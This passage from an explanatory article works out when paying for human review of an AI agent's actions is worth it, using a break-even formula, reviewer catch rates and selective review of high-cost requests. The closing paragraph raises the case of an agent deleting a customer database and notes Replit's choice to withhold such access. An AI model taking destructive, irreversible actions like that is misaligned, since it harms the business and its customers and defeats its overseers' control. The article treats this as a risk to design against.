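Review halves the cost when an error costs $200 but quadruples it when an error costs $20. The break-even point is about $89 per error, because the reviewer prevents 45 errors for $4,000. In general, if a review costs *r*, the agent is wrong with probability *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and each error costs *L*, review is worth paying for when

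*r* < *e* × *c* × *L*.

At an error rate of 1%, the break-even point rises to $444 per error. The trial also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If it is 3%, the break-even point is about $148, and if it is 8%, about $56. A shop whose errors cost $100 each can't tell from 300 requests whether review is worthwhile, though it doesn't lose much by choosing wrongly.

The reviewer's catch rate matters just as much. Reviewers with approval fatigue may catch only half of the errors. If each error costs $200, the cost with review then rises from $5,000 to $9,000, which wipes out nearly all the benefit. The shop can measure the catch rate by slipping known mistakes into the queue, preferably real ones that the agent made in the trial.

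The shop can also review only the requests where errors are expensive. Suppose an error costs $20 on 900 of the 1,000 requests and $1,820 on the other 100, so the average is still $200. Reviewing only those 100 costs $400. On average, the errors that review misses cost another $910, and errors on the unreviewed requests cost $900. The total is $2,210, less than half the cost of reviewing every request.

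This works because the shop can see the size of a refund before paying it. The agent's own confidence would be a much less reliable way to choose which requests to review, because many agents in the Princeton study were poor at telling their successes from their failures.

An average is only useful for losses the shop can afford. If one request in 100,000 could lead the agent to delete the customer database, at a cost of $1 million, that adds only $10 per request to the average. If a review costs more than $10, skipping it would look cheaper under the formula, even though a single deletion could close the shop. The better protection is to give the agent no access to anything it could destroy, as Replit did.
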